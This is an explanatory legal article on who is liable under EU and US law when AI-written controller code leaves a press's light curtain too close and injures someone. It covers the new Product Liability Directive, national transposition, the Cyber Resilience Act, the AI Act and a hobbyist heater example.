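The customer must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the European Union's directive makes this easier. The court presumes that the press was defective if the owner withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, if the press did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the press obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. The owner can rebut each presumption.

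In this case, an expert could measure the stopping time and show that the light curtain was too close. Crushed fingers are a typical result of that mistake, so the customer would not need to explain how the language model came to write the program.

Proof would be harder if a model had been running the press live, because nobody could be sure of reproducing its decision. The directive has a further presumption for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The customer then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, the customer need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is difficult.

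The owner could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Some countries restrict this defence, but it would fail here anyway, because a simple measurement would have found the defect. The customer's carelessness is not a complete defence either. A court can reduce the compensation for the customer's own fault, but manufacturers have to expect some lapses of concentration around machinery.

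Companies can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a faulty dosing program killed the fish on a farm, the farmer would have to rely on a contract or on other national law.

#### The press maker and the AI company

The original manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence doesn't work for defects caused by software or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control, such as a faulty update that it supplied or approved. Leaving the controller open to programming does not count as approval, according to the recitals.

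The AI company's position is less clear. Its coding agent is software and therefore a product, but the recitals exclude "the mere source code of software", which they treat as information. The agent delivered source code, and the owner turned it into a running program. A clause in the AI company's terms of use could not remove the customer's rights under the directive, but the customer would have to show that the agent itself was defective and that this caused the injury. That would be difficult if the request to raise output didn't mention the light curtain.

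### Countries that miss the deadline

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only three of the 27 that had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

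In a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, the customer generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the customer may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Connected machines and AI safety components

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. It would apply to the maker of a networked press, but it deals with security, not stopping distances. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). When attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according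 to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

A later software change can be a substantial modification under this law too, for example if it alters the product's intended purpose (recitals reproduced by Springlex, 2024). But someone who makes such a change becomes a manufacturer under the Act only if they supply the product to others, so the press owner does not become one.

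The AI Act regulates AI systems, and a fixed program that an AI wrote probably isn't one, because it doesn't infer anything when it runs. The Act would matter if a learned model decided when to stop the press. AI that serves as a safety component is "high-risk" under the Act if the product needs an independent assessment, and the AI's provider has duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products such as machinery, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers have also discussed leaving AI in machinery mainly to the machinery rules, so an owner planning such a system should check the current text.

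### The same accident in the United States

US federal law has no general rule that turns a factory owner into a manufacturer for modifying a machine. It regulates the owner as an employer. The workplace-safety rule for mechanical power presses requires a light curtain to be farther from the tool than 63 inches a second multiplied by the stopping time:

63 in/s × 0.45 s = 28.4 in, or 72 cm

The curtain is at 60 cm, so the employer has broken the rule, no matter who wrote the program. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can fine the employer, but the worker doesn't receive the money.

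State workers' compensation pays for treatment and part of lost wages without proof of fault, and normally rules out a lawsuit against the employer. The worker can still sue the press maker under state product-liability law. In many states, the maker has a defence if a later modification caused the injury, although some courts also consider whether the maker should have foreseen the modification. A claim against the AI company would be less certain than in Europe, because US courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

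### A hobbyist's heater

Now suppose that a hobbyist has an AI rewrite the firmware of an electric heater at home, and the heater burns a guest. Most of the factory owner's duties fall away:

| | Factory owner after a substantial modification | Hobbyist with a heater for personal use |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and declare compliance with the machinery rules | Yes | No |
| Keep technical documents for ten years | Yes | No |
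| Pay for injuries without proof of carelessness | Probably, if the injured person isn't an employee | No |
| Pay for injuries caused by carelessness | Yes, with limits for employees | Yes |

The European Union's machinery rules don't cover household appliances, which fall under other product laws. Even when the rules cover a machine, such as a garage lathe, a non-professional who modifies it for personal use doesn't become its manufacturer. The liability directive applies only to products supplied or put into service in the course of a commercial activity. The guest would therefore have to prove under national law that the hobbyist was careless, for instance in bypassing the overheating cut-out.

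Publishing the firmware as free, open-source software doesn't change this if it happens outside a business. Selling twenty modified heaters does, because the hobbyist is then supplying products commercially. A free program on a company's website falls between these cases. Januschewsky, a software developer and not a lawyer, thinks the business setting probably matters more than the program being free.

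The heater's original maker can use the same defence as the press maker if the new firmware caused the burn. The maker is still liable for a cut-out that was faulty when it left the factory. Under the recitals, a court may also find an unmodified heater defective if it overheats because its internet connection fails.

### Questions no court has answered

The new liability directive covers no product until 9 December, and no court has yet applied it. Software clearly counts as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a machine and resells it can clearly be liable as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether an owner who modifies the press and keeps it is liable. "Putting into service" means the first commercial use of a product that has not been placed on the market before, but this press was sold in 2019. The recitals describe a substantially modified product as a new one, so the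 owner is probably liable, but a court would have to confirm this.

The customer might avoid this problem by suing over the program alone. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the program is software that the company first used in its business. On that reading, the owner could be liable even if moving the light curtain would have been enough. Januschewsky argues that purely internal use of software doesn't make someone a manufacturer. That seems right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to a program that moves a press.

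Article 15 of the European Union's directive forbids national law to limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. When a German employer is also the manufacturer, an injured worker could argue that this rule overrides the employer's protection from lawsuits. The employer would answer that the directive was not meant to replace workplace insurance.

If the press maker supplies an agent that rewrites the program every week, the maker has foreseen that the program will change, but not how. A court would have to decide whether that is enough to stop a dangerous rewrite from being a substantial modification. The maker would probably remain liable either way because, under the recitals, manufacturers are responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. An owner who connects an independent agent could not pass responsibility to the maker so easily.

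National differences may also need a ruling. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that EU lawmakers also disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Such rules could make it easier to sue the company behind the coding agent.
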